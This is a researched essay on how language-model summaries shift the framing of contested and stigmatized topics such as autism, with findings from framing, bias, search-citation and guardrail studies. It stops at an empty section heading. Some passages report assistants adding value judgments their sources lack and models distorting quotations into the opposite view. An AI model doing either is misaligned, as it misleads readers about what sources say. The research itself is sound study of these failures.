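# Whose framing wins when a language model summarizes contested or stigmatized topics

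## What framing is and where a summarizer chooses it

In the study of communication, framing is the selection and emphasis in a text that suggest what a problem is, what causes it, how to judge it and what to do about it. Framing matters for summaries because they leave out most of their source, and the summarizer chooses what stays. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and the AI answers in search engines, now do much of this work. On a disputed or stigmatized subject, they draw on texts that describe the same thing differently. Clinicians, people with first-hand experience and the popular press often use different vocabularies, and a summary of a few sentences can seldom give them all equal weight.

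### Entman's four functions

A standard definition comes from communication research. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, built it on two ideas, selection and salience. Whoever frames a subject picks out certain parts of it and gives them salience, so that an audience is more likely to notice them, find meaning in them or remember them. The selection promotes a view of the matter, and that view can do four things:

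- define a problem, by setting out what some agent is doing and at what cost or benefit
- diagnose its causes
- make a moral judgment about those causes and their effects
- suggest a remedy

Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in American foreign news. Reports that used it presented certain civil wars as problems, identified communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side. A frame need not perform all four of these functions, and few texts do. A single sentence may perform several of them, while many sentences perform none.

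Frames appear in loaded words, but also in stock phrases, in the choice of whom to quote, and in what a text omits. In an example Entman takes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, a disease threatens 600 people. "200 will be saved" and "400 will die" describe the same outcome, and neither contains a false or abusive word.

Entman also argued that journalists can follow the rules of objective reporting and still convey a single dominant frame. Scattering a few contrary facts through a story does not make a second interpretation as easy for an inattentive reader to notice as the first. The same goes for a summary that adds a dissenting clause at the end. But a frame in a text does not always influence readers, because they bring frames of their own.

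*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) gives two one-sentence summaries of a BBC story. In the one written by a person, a study reports that sellers in South Africa passed off donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. In the one written by a model, a "growing scandal" over meat products has hit the country. Both can be consistent with the facts, but only the second contains a judgment. If the BBC article did not treat the matter as a scandal, the model's sentence shows framing drift, a difference between a summary's frame and its source's. If the article did, the model has inherited the frame and repeats the source's judgment without attribution.

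### How a language model writes a summary

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "so long and thanks for", after which "all" has a high probability and "of" a low one. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

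A model summarizes by the same procedure. The textbook chapter *Transformers and Large Language Models* describes how a model that has learned only to predict text can summarize an article if the user adds "tl;dr" (short for "too long; didn't read") after it. On the web, a summary tends to follow those letters, so the model is likely to continue with one. Developers train current models further. After a first stage on enormous quantities of web text, they train the model on instructions paired with responses, including requests to summarize. In a third stage, people or other models compare two responses to the same request, and training pushes the model toward the preferred one. In a fourth, developers train it on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

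This procedure produces a summary's content and its frame together. "Disorder" and "difference" are both candidates for the next word, and if the model picks "disorder", words like "symptoms" and "treatment" become more likely to follow. A chatbot's operator can also shift the odds through a system prompt, an instruction that, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, the software silently places before the user's text to set the model's role and tone.

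Many questions come with no text to summarize. For these a system adds retrieval, the step in which it fetches documents for the model to read before it answers. Jurafsky and Martin give the basic recipe: a search program returns the *k* most relevant passages from a collection, the software puts them into a prompt along with the question, and the model writes an answer. In symbols, the probability of an answer with words x₁ to xₙ is

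p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ p(xᵢ | R(q); instruction; q; x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where q is the question and R(q) the set of retrieved passages. Each word thus depends on the passages, the instruction, the question and the words already written.

"Relevant" here means only that a passage is similar to the question. The classic method scores a document by the words it shares with the question, and gives rare words more weight than common ones. In a collection of Shakespeare's 37 plays, "Romeo", which occurs in one play, gets a weight of 1.57, and "good", which occurs in all of them, gets zero. The method therefore favors pages in clinical language when a question asks about "autism spectrum disorder symptoms". Newer methods compare numerical representations of meaning, so a page can match without using the same words. Neither kind of score measures whether the set of passages represents the people who have something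 to say about the topic.

Commercial systems add steps. Google's AI search features use its ordinary ranking systems to find pages and also break a question into several related ones, according to its guide for website owners. For "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", the extra queries might cover the best herbicides, removal without chemicals, and prevention. All three accept the user's definition of the problem and differ only in the remedy. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes a similar process, in which ChatGPT typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries and may send more specific ones after it gets the first results.

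The newest systems, deep research agents, repeat this cycle many times. *QUEST* (2026) describes how they split a complex task into intermediate goals, run searches, examine sources and write a report with citations. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents them as a way to handle open-ended tasks that are beyond a single round of retrieval. Each round of searching can turn up a missing viewpoint, but it can also reinforce the framing of the first query.

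In the basic recipe, the model has no special training for the task. Developers give it the passages and, according to Jurafsky and Martin, hope it works out which ones are useful. The recipe has no rule for what to do when useful passages describe the same matter differently.

### Contested subjects and stigmatized ones

A subject is contested when informed people disagree about it, and stigmatized when the people it concerns lose standing because of it. *On Stigma and its Public Health Implications* breaks stigma into parts: people label a human difference, link the label to negative stereotypes, separate "us" from "them", and treat those they label as lower in status, which leads to discrimination and unequal outcomes. All of this takes social, economic or political power, so a group without power can dislike another group but cannot stigmatize it.

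A topic can be contested or stigmatized without being both. Geologists have argued over how much volcanic eruptions contributed to the extinction of the dinosaurs, but the question carries no stigma for anyone alive. People who have had leprosy still face exclusion, although it is settled that a bacterium causes the disease and antibiotics cure it.

A summary of a contested subject can go wrong by taking a side without saying so. If the subject is stigmatized, a summary can harm people by repeating a label that ties them to a stereotype, even when nobody disputes the facts. Autism is both contested and stigmatized, so a summary of it can fail in either way.

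### Four kinds of disagreement

Some disagreements are about facts. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) starts with two people who disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils or in tempera. Both know what "painted in oils" means, so examining the paint would show who is right. Whether vaccines cause autism is also a factual question, and research has shown that they do not.

Other disagreements are about concepts, and the parties lack the shared understanding assumed in Gallie's picture example. *I Am Human, Just Like You* (Le, 2024), a first-person study by an author with autism and ADHD, describes the main dispute of this kind. Under the medical model of disability, autism is an impairment in the individual, while under the social model, disability arises mainly because society fails to accommodate people. Advocates of neurodiversity, the idea that human brains vary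 naturally, adopted the social model in protest against talk of a cure. Brain scans can't settle the dispute, because the parties can accept every scan and still disagree about what counts as a disorder. Le thinks the choice between the models is a false one. Critics of the medical model object to its negative view of autistic people, critics of the social model object that it leaves out traits that are painful or disabling in any surroundings, and many neurodiversity advocates accept that both the person and the environment play a part.

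A third kind concerns words. Two people can agree on the facts and the concept and still disagree over whether to say "person with autism" or "autistic person". Le uses "autistic person" as a personal preference and warns readers not to infer anyone else's preference from it. Writers cannot always avoid the dispute by choosing a new term. Entman, drawing on the sociologist William Gamson, notes that once a term is widely accepted, a writer who uses another risks losing credibility or not being understood.

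Finally, people may differ in their values. Two people might agree that autism is a disability, that genes contribute to it and that noisy offices make it worse, but still disagree about whether public money should go first to genetic research or to changes in workplaces.

One kind is easy to mistake for another because a single sentence can take a position on several. "Autism is a disorder that calls for early treatment" reads like a report of fact, but it also takes a position on what autism is, what to call it and what to do about it. A summary can also make the opposite mistake, known as false balance, by presenting the vaccine question as an open debate and so treating a settled fact as a matter of outlook.

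### Three passages on adult autism

The following three passages are invented, and each imitates a different kind of text that a system might retrieve when asked about autism in adults.

In the manner of a diagnostic manual:

> Adults with autism spectrum disorder show persistent deficits in social communication, together with restricted and repetitive behavior. The condition begins in early development and has a substantial genetic component. Symptoms impair functioning at work and in relationships. Clinicians should assess co-occurring anxiety and depression and offer structured psychosocial intervention.

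In the manner of an autistic adult:

> I got my diagnosis at 41. I am autistic, and nothing in me needs fixing. The office wears me out, with its strip lights and compulsory small talk. By Friday I can barely speak. With written instructions and a quiet room, I do my job well.

In the manner of a magazine feature:

> For decades Daniel's family thought he was just difficult. Then, at 38, he learned the answer was autism. Clinics report two-year waiting lists as thousands of adults suspect they share this hidden condition. Daniel still struggles with parties, but he has a gift for spotting errors that his employer calls uncanny.

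Entman's four functions fall out as follows.

| Function | Manual | Autistic adult | Magazine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Deficits that impair functioning | An office that exhausts | A condition that went unrecognized |
| Cause | Early development and genes | Strip lights and compulsory small talk | A family's misreading and, by implication, slow clinics |
| Judgment | The person functions below a norm; nobody is to blame | The person is fine; the workplace is at fault | Sympathy for Daniel, admiration for his gift |
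| Remedy | Assessment and psychosocial intervention | Written instructions and a quiet room | Diagnosis, implied by "the answer" |

Nothing in the three passages conflicts as a matter of fact. Even the causes are compatible, since they are causes of different things: of the condition, of one person's exhaustion, and of Daniel's lost decades. Checking facts will therefore not tell a summarizer which passage to follow. Here are two one-sentence summaries of the set:

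> A. Autism spectrum disorder impairs adults' functioning at work and in relationships, though one adult with the condition reports working well in a quiet room with written instructions, and thousands more suspect they have it.

> B. An autistic adult can work well in a quiet room with written instructions, though one diagnostic manual describes autism as a disorder that impairs functioning at work and in relationships. Thousands more people suspect that they are autistic.

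Both sentences are accurate and use the same three pieces of information. In A, the manual's claim is presented as fact and the autistic adult's claim is attributed to "one adult". B reverses this. A reader of A would look for the difficulty in the person and the remedy in a clinic, while a reader of B would look at the room. Both sentences omit genes, Daniel's gift and the exhaustion by Friday. The exhaustion is the only detail in the first-person passage that supports the manual's talk of impairment.

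### Where a frame enters

A frame can enter a summary at five points, which come roughly in order. The earlier points limit the later ones. For example, careful wording cannot restore a passage that the search never returned.

1. Training data. This sets what a model produces by default, before it has any documents to read. Developers of open models train mainly on Common Crawl, a series of snapshots of the web, along with more carefully curated material such as Wikipedia and books. Jurafsky and Martin point out that authors in the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of this text. They add that the filters developers use to remove toxic material often discard harmless writing, for instance in African American English. A filter that reacts to words of abuse might likewise discard the testimony of people who describe being abused.

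2. Retrieval. The user's phrasing, the rewritten queries and the ranking decide which documents the model reads. If all the queries about adult autism contain "symptoms" or "treatment", the manual is likely to arrive and the autistic adult may not.

3. Judging which source to believe. The three invented passages happen to be compatible. Add a fourth, in which a parent blames a vaccine, and the model faces a source conflict, in which two documents support incompatible answers. It has to prefer one, report both or fall back on what it absorbed in training.

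4. Dividing the space. Coverage is the share of a source's content that reaches the summary. The magazine passage contributes one clause to A and one clause to B, and a longer summary could have given it half the text. Order belongs here as well, since whatever opens a one-sentence summary becomes its subject.

5. Wording. The last choices are the smallest: "disorder" or "condition", "reports" or "can", a claim with its source attached or without. A and B differ in little else apart from their order.

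## How summaries change the framing of their sources

Framing drift occurs when a model adds a frame that its source lacks or changes the frame that its source has. If the summary keeps the source's frame but omits the attribution, the frame is inherited and there is no drift.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study in which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists check chatbots' answers to questions about the news, gives two clear examples of changed framing. When the German broadcaster ZDF asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Perplexity answered that he had used a "politically motivated formula". Neither of the two ZDF sources it cited contained that description, so Perplexity had added the framing. When Czech Radio asked what NATO does, Microsoft's Copilot stated as fact that membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history.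 Copilot took this view from an interview with a politician, Alexandr Vondra, but didn't name him.

A changed frame is harder to spot than a factual error. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) discusses a 2002 news report that quoted campaign groups' condemnation of an American climate plan word for word. A model that writes "The NGOs criticized the US plan" gets the event right but loses the force of the condemnation, which the journalist had chosen to keep. A summary also changes the frame when it drops a source's hedges or smooths out a life story.

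As with the "growing scandal" over meat, readers cannot tell from the summary alone which of these has happened. A test of framing drift therefore has to compare each summary with its source, which some published tests do not do.

### Why accuracy scores miss a frame

Researchers usually score a summary's accuracy by checking its statements against the source. SummaC, a common score, uses a model that predicts whether one text follows from another. In newer audits, a large language model splits the summary into sentences and labels each one as supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

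A check of whether the source supports each sentence in a summary will pass an inherited frame, because the source contains the claim. A changed frame usually passes too. For example, if the source says that groups condemned a plan, it also supports a summary saying that they criticized it. An added frame is more likely to fail because nothing in the source supports it, but one loaded adjective in an otherwise correct sentence may pass. A checker that does flag the adjective will put it in the same category as harmless background information. The check doesn't detect omissions, because it only examines sentences that are in the summary.

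Liscio and colleagues found that summaries can differ substantially in moral framing while scoring about the same on accuracy. They took 60 news articles in which human annotators had marked the morally loaded words, and had three models summarize each article in up to 200 words under different instructions. Given a plain request, Llama-3-70B kept an average of 5.85 of the marked words. Given the annotators' list of words to preserve, it kept 10.02. Its accuracy scores fell only slightly, from 0.39 to 0.37 on SummaC and from 3.76 to 3.72 on QAFactEval. Telling it to preserve the moral framing, without giving it the list, raised the count only to 6.49.

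Human readers noticed the difference, though it was small. Crowd workers highlighted the passages they considered morally framed and rated how well the summaries preserved each one. The average was 3.15 out of 5 for the plain summaries and 3.33 for those based on the list. The human evaluations also revealed a risk that a model told to keep moral language will add some to neutral passages.

The order in which a model reads its sources can also shift a summary without affecting its accuracy score. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three articles about abortion. Each set had one article in favor of abortion rights, one against and one neutral. The model received each set in all six possible orders and was asked for a neutral overview that fairly represented all sides. Whatever its stance, an article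 was closer in meaning to the overview when it came first than when it came second or third. Position explained a modest 4 to 7 percent of the variation in similarity. It had no significant effect on scores from SummaC, which measures factual consistency.

In the EBU study, 45% of assistants' news answers had at least one significant problem, but that figure mostly reflects faults other than framing. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in May and June 2025, and their journalists rated 2,709 answers.

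| What the journalists judged | Answers with a significant problem | Nearest framing fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% | None |
| Accuracy | 20% | None |
| Context | 14% | Omission of a fact or view the reader needs |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | Inherited frame |
| Editorialization | 6% | Added frame |

One answer can have several problems, so the rows add up to more than 45%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, which accounts for much of the total. "Editorialization" means that the assistant added a value judgment that was not in the source it cited. The 6% figure probably understates how often that happened, because the journalists looked for it only in the 2,221 answers that referred to their own organization's reporting. The rates they reported also ranged from 2% at one broadcaster to 15% at another, and the study was not designed to show whether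 such differences came from the judges, the languages or the assistants.

The assistants in the EBU study also found their own sources, so some of the faults arose before they summarized anything. The study's figures are therefore a poor guide to how a model summarizes an article it is given.

### Counting framed summaries

Pastorino and Moosavi built Frame In, Frame Out (FIFO), a benchmark for framing. It draws on XSum, a collection of BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary written by a human. It contains 15,499 summaries from 27 systems, ranging from small models such as BART and FLAN-T5 to GPT-4, Claude and Llama.

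A summary counts as framed if its emphasis, omissions or wording favor one interpretation of the event, for instance by assigning responsibility or passing judgment. A summary that conveys only the core event counts as not framed. Three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo) classified every summary by majority vote.

To check this jury's reliability, Pastorino and Moosavi had an expert in framing analysis label 320 of the summaries by hand and settle doubtful cases with a second expert. Agreement between the jury and the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.616, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts agreed with the jury on 77.8% of the summaries it labeled framed, and found a frame in 16.3% of those it labeled not framed.

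These two percentages serve as weights that correct the jury's count. The calibrated framing rate of a set S of summaries is the average weight:

FR(S) = (1/|S|) Σ wₛ

where wₛ is 0.778 if the jury called summary s framed and 0.163 if it did not. Suppose the jury marks 60 of 100 summaries as framed. The rate is then

0.60 × 0.778 + 0.40 × 0.163 = 0.467 + 0.065 = 0.53

The correction lowers the jury's figure here, but it would raise a very low one. If the jury judged none of a system's summaries to be framed, the calibrated rate would still be 0.163, and if it judged all of them to be framed, the rate would be 0.778. The correction also narrows the gaps between systems, so a 10-point difference in the jury's count becomes about 6 points in the calibrated rate.

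Human writers also use framing. Their calibrated rate is about 53% in political news, the same as in the worked case, and 31% in health and science. With the same weights, 31% corresponds to about 24 jury votes in 100. Nearly all the large models exceeded the human rate in politics, and many did so in health and science, which would include most news about autism.

Large models such as GPT-4 used framing significantly more often than small ones. Part of the reason may be that the small models wrote poorly, leaving little framing to detect. Within a single model family, larger versions tended to use framing slightly less. Training on XSum's human-written summaries made a clearer difference, lowering framing rates by 8 to 19 points compared with the base versions. Pastorino and Moosavi conclude that training may matter more than size.

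FIFO measures whether a summary contains a frame, not whether its framing differs from the article's, so a faithful summary of a framed article also counts as framed. The human baseline helps because people and models summarized articles from the same collection. A model that scores above the baseline frames its summaries more often than the human writers did, but the comparison doesn't show which of those frames came from the articles.

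Another weakness is that the calibration applies the same pair of weights to every system, even though a verdict of "framed" is less likely to be right for a system that rarely frames. The systems are also old. Pastorino and Moosavi took the summaries from two collections published in 2024, and some of the models, such as GPT-2, are much older.

### Shifts in tone

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, compared each summary with its source. They sampled 1,000 news interviews from CNN and NPR and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, and had four models summarize them. GPT-4o-mini then labeled every source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The framing-change rate is the share of summaries whose label differs from their source's.

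| Model | Product reviews | News interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |

The study's headline figure, 21.86%, is the average of these eight numbers. The lower rates of about 15% apply only to product reviews, and three of the four models did worse on news. Outright reversals were rare. In the news interviews, a negative source became a neutral summary in 9% to 13% of cases, and a neutral source became a negative summary in 7% to 9%. In the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, and this accounts for most of Phi-3-mini's high rate.

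Alessa and colleagues use "framing" to mean sentiment, but much of a frame can change while the sentiment stays the same. For example, a summary of the autistic adult's passage could attribute the exhaustion to autism rather than to strip lights and compulsory small talk. This would change the stated cause and the implied remedy, but the sentiment label could stay the same.

Some of the labels are also debatable. One reviewer praised a Samsung tablet's apps and wallpapers, complained about its storage and battery, and returned it. GPT-4o-mini labeled this review neutral and its summary negative. But the reviewer wrote of being disappointed, so one could argue that the summary accurately reflected the review's main point.

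Instructing the model to avoid bias did little to reduce framing changes. Alessa and colleagues tried 18 remedies across all the problems they studied, including a prompt that told the model to be an unbiased summarizer and not to alter the text's sentiment. For Llama-3-8B, that prompt cut the framing-change rate on news from 21.9% to 21.0% but raised it on reviews from 14.5% to 15.2%. Making negative words less likely during generation lowered the rate on reviews to 13.6%, but by their measure the share of summaries that relied too heavily on the beginning of the review rose from 7.0% to 18.4%.

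### Partisan news

On political subjects, the worry is that a summary will favor one side. At the AAAI conference in 2025, Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, presented a test on 20,344 American news articles about abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. They asked four models (LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and PaLM-2) for three summaries of every article: one aligned with the Democrats, one aligned with the Republicans and one neutral. They then trained a classifier to tell the neutral summaries from the partisan ones and defined a polarization index:

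P = diff(Democratic, neutral) − diff(Republican, neutral)

Here, diff measures how well the classifier tells two sets of summaries apart. P is negative if the classifier confuses neutral summaries with Democratic ones more often than with Republican ones. P was negative on all five topics, with averages from −2.05% for LGBTQ+ rights to −3.63% for guns. The most negative single value, −9.49%, was also for guns.

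In one example, an article reported hoax calls about shootings at schools in New Mexico. The supposedly neutral summary stated that the incidents highlighted an "urgent need for gun control".

The average differences are small, and their meaning is unclear because the index doesn't compare each summary with its article. If the articles used more Democratic vocabulary, a faithful neutral summary would too. The result also depends on how each model portrays partisans. A model that portrays Democrats as mild and Republicans as extreme would produce a negative P even if its neutral summaries were balanced.

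Models made more blatant changes in a related task. In *Fair or Framed?*, seven models wrote news articles from sets of opinions for and against various positions. Despite explicit instructions not to distort, they altered a supporter's statement to express the opposite view in 33 to 38 percent of quotations. These rates do not carry over to summaries, because writing an article gives a model more freedom than summarizing one.

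### Browser summaries in 2026

The most recent large test covers products that people use every day. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) summarized 13,777 political news articles from 15 American outlets with the built-in summary function of each of three browsers: Google Chrome with Gemini, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, and Perplexity's Comet. They collected the 41,331 summaries in February and March 2026 and had GPT-5.2 rate the political slant of each article and summary on the same scale.

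The summaries were usually at least as neutral as their sources. They were less slanted than the original for 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones, and 94.7% of neutral articles received neutral summaries. The browsers also toned down emotion, especially anger. They reduced anger when summarizing 56.1% of the articles that expressed it and introduced it when summarizing only 2.3% of those that did not. The gap was smaller for fear, at 21.2% and 11.7%.

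These percentages also mean that about seven in ten slanted articles produced summaries that were no less slanted. Those summaries may have inherited the articles' frames, or they may have properly attributed the slanted claims. The audit did not measure attribution, so its results don't distinguish the two cases.

The toning down differed by party. Summaries were more neutral than the source for 41.2% of articles favorable to Republicans, but for only 22.6% of articles hostile to them. For Democrats, the figures were nearly equal, at 34.9% and 33.3%. Xia and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from how the articles express their stances. For example, if praise tends to be expressed in adjectives and criticism in reported events, a summary that drops adjectives and keeps events will weaken the praise more.

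Comparing the browsers gives the best evidence that a summary can be accurate and still change its source's framing. Edge was the most accurate, with 88.3% of its summary sentences supported by the article, against 83.4% for Comet and 76.6% for Chrome. It also changed its sources' tone the most, reducing the slant of 53% of right-leaning articles (28% for Chrome, 19% for Comet) and toning down anger in 73% of angry articles (53% for Chrome, 42% for Comet).

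A calmer summary still has a different frame from its source, even if many readers will welcome calmer news. One summary of the autistic adult's passage is "An autistic adult finds office environments challenging and benefits from accommodations." This is accurate enough, but in the original the adult blamed the office and insisted that nothing in them needed fixing. The summary omits that blame, and the word "challenging" leaves open whether the trouble lies in the office or in the person. Xia and colleagues found that 72.7% of articles with a personal tone received a more impersonal summary, so testimony of this kind is especially likely to lose its original framing.

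The cause of the flattening is uncertain. *Multilingual Sentiment Aware Text Summarization* (2026) calls the shift toward neutral tone "sentiment drift" and hypothesizes that it arises when developers train a model to give responses that people prefer. A mathematical penalty used in that training keeps the model close to its earlier behavior and may also flatten emotion. Xia and colleagues could not test such explanations because the companies do not disclose how their summary functions work.

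The audit may not conflict with FIFO, in which large models framed more than people did, because the two tests differ in almost every respect. FIFO's models summarized BBC articles in one sentence, while the browsers wrote longer summaries of articles from across the political spectrum. A model can easily add a frame to a restrained report and remove one from a partisan column. FIFO also counts any interpretive emphasis, whereas Xia and colleagues measured slant and emotion. A summary could be neutral between the parties and free of anger but still present autism purely as a medical problem.

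GPT-5.2's ratings matched a human annotator's in 80% of cases for slant and 74% for fear, so the finer differences are somewhat uncertain. The results apply only to the products as they were in early 2026. Companies have since released stronger models, and no comparable audit of those had appeared by early December.

### What readers do with a frame

These changes in framing matter mainly if they affect readers. A project at UCLA is designed to examine how model summaries alter the political lean, framing and facts of news about Israel and Palestine, and to use surveys to see how those changes affect people's perception of antisemitism and Islamophobia. Its abstract describes this design but gives no results. In other experiments, researchers prepare summaries specifically to show to readers.

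The largest of these studies is *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025). In April 2025, 2,004 American adults looked at a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had the same twelve results for its topic, in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Most participants' pages also had an AI summary of about 100 words, at the top or in the middle, while the control group's pages had none. Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o to draw only on the twelve results and to emphasize only the benefits or only the harms. The summaries therefore contained no information that the control group lacked, and differed from the full set of results only in selection and emphasis.

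People's attitudes shifted toward the framing of the summary they saw. On a six-point scale, people who saw a benefit summary rated the product or practice 0.38 points higher than the control group did, and people who saw a harm summary rated it 0.40 points lower. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small by the usual conventions. Still, the two summary groups differed by almost 0.8 points, even though both were given the same twelve results.

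Harm summaries also shifted people's intentions and policy support by about a third of a point each. Benefit summaries had no significant effect on either. The difference between the two kinds of summary was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that harm summaries are more persuasive.

Where a summary appeared on the page mattered less than whether it appeared at all. A harm summary moved attitudes by about 0.53 points at the top of the page and about 0.27 in the middle, a difference of 0.26 points. For benefit summaries, the difference was 0.15 points and not significant. Placement had no significant effect on intentions or policy support for either type of summary.

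Benefit summaries had more effect on people who knew little about the topic and on those who trusted AI more. This is discouraging for stigmatized conditions, because someone who has just been diagnosed, or whose child has, may know little about the condition and rely on the first summary they see.

The experiment probably overstates the effect of an ordinary summary, because Xu and colleagues made theirs one-sided on purpose, and the slant a model adds without being told to is usually milder. Participants also could not click on the results and saw invented web addresses instead of familiar names. They answered the questions immediately afterward, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts. On the other hand, they saw only one summary, while someone who uses a search engine every day may see the same framing many times.

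People may not notice when a summary influences them. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 278 participants on Amazon's AI summaries of product reviews. The summaries changed participants' opinions of the products, and negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones. Participants said they preferred other users' reviews, but they often underestimated how much the AI summaries had affected their judgment.

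A summary can also mislead people about who thinks what. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, had 144 people read simulated online discussions of political topics with one of two kinds of AI summary. One gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed, and it pulled people toward the majority more strongly than the comments alone did. The other described the discussion in prose. In polarized threads, it gave people a false impression of balance, and they changed their opinions less.

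## Which sources reach the summary

Most of the tests of framing drift gave the model a text to summarize. In everyday use, filters, search and citation also determine which texts a summary can draw on. This process, called source selection, starts when developers prepare training data.

### Filters before training, guardrails after it

Many developers filter the web text they use for training and also add a guardrail, a second model that blocks users' requests and the main model's answers if it classifies them as unsafe. Both the filter and the guardrail can remove harmless writing about a stigmatized group if it contains words that also appear in abuse.

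Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four published filters and three guardrails on English sentences from Common Crawl. Two of the filters are word lists, Hatebase for slurs and Shutterstock for sexual vocabulary. The other two, Dolma and HateBERT, are classifiers that score text for toxicity or hate. The guardrails are Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which was released with a research benchmark. The table gives the share of sentences each system flagged among those that mention cisgender (not transgender) people and among those that mention transgender people.

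| System | Type | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | Filter | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Dolma | Filter | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| Hatebase | Filter | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| HateBERT | Filter | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | Guardrail | 43.6% | 68.3% |
| MD-Judge | Guardrail | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Llama Guard | Guardrail | 21.5% | 38.1% |

All three guardrails, but only one of the four filters, flagged transgender mentions at least about one and a half times as often as cisgender ones. That filter matters because it uses the same word list as the developers of C4, a well-known training collection, and a word list flags words regardless of context. Earlier research that Stranisci and colleagues cite found that such lists also remove non-pornographic writing by queer people and sex educators.

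According to the paper, these percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so the table doesn't show how much of all writing about either group a filter would remove. If 1,000 sentences mentioned transgender people and the four filters together flagged 50 of them, a rate of 76.8% would mean that Shutterstock flagged about 38 sentences, or 3.8% of the thousand. The published rates don't exactly fit the paper's description, though. If every sentence had at least one flag, the four filters' rates for each group would add up to at least 100%, but the rates for cisgender mentions add up to 77%.

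It is also unclear whether the guardrails reacted to the mention of transgender people or to sexual terms in the same sentences. In this sample, sentences about transgender people contained terms from the sexual word list more often, which is what the Shutterstock row measures. The same doubt applies to the most extreme result. Of the mentions of Central Americans, Llama Guard flagged 95.9%, but 99.3% contained a term from the sexual word list.

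To see whether people would make the same decisions, two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and said whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that guardrails flagged. Their most common reason for keeping text was that it contained practical information. For instance, Dolma had flagged a sentence about scraping skin to examine a wart, and one student worried that people with the condition would lose health information. For 16 sentences, the reason was that the text was first-person testimony.

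Two annotators are too few to represent how people in general judge harm, and these two agreed on 85% of their decisions. Stranisci and colleagues chose many of the sentences because the automated systems disagreed about them. Such borderline sentences are probably more worth keeping than typical flagged text, so the two percentages are likely too high for flagged text as a whole. The guardrails received web sentences as if a user had typed them, so the audit did not test how they treat a finished summary.

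A model can inherit a frame from training alone, and its training data depends on who publishes the most as well as on what filters remove. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* of whether models had absorbed Chinese state-coordinated media. Several GPT and Claude models reproduced distinctive phrases from that material, at rates from 3% to nearly 10%. Researchers also found that models answer questions about China's leaders more favorably in Chinese than in English, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

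### What search systems cite

*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of how sources reach a summary. It compares how four systems responded to 11,000 questions that people had typed into Google, 1,000 on each of 11 topics. The systems were GPT-4o-mini without web access, GPT-4o-mini with web search, Google's AI Overviews (the summaries at the top of its results) and ordinary Google search. All but the first cite or list sources.

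| Share of cited domains | GPT-4o-mini with search | Google AI Overviews | Ordinary Google results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedias and reference | 27.3% | 10.3% | 11.0% |
| Social media and forums | 0.1% | 8.5% | 13.4% |
| News | 7.2% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Government and institutions | 7.0% | 8.5% | 7.9% |
| Nonprofit (.org) sites | 8.4% | 11.9% | 10.9% |
| Video | 6.9% | 3.7% | 3.3% |
| Other | 43.0% | 54.0% | 51.0% |

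GPT-4o-mini cited almost no forums, and over a quarter of its citations went to reference works. Google's overviews had roughly the same mix of sources as its ordinary results, with somewhat fewer forums. The overviews' 100 most-cited domains overlapped by 68% with the top 100 in Google's ordinary results, while GPT-4o-mini's list overlapped with each of those lists by only about a quarter. Government sites had a similar share in all three.

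Each answer also cited few sources. GPT-4o-mini typically cited three, while a page of Google results has about ten links. With three citations, a system can easily miss a group with views on a contested subject, even if it has no general bias against that group.

Averages over all topics can mislead about any one of them. Quora, a question-and-answer forum, appeared among the overviews' sources for 21% of religion questions, compared with 8% overall. Huang and colleagues grouped health with physics and biology under science, so the table cannot show where a system gets its account of a stigmatized condition.

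### Fewer hedges

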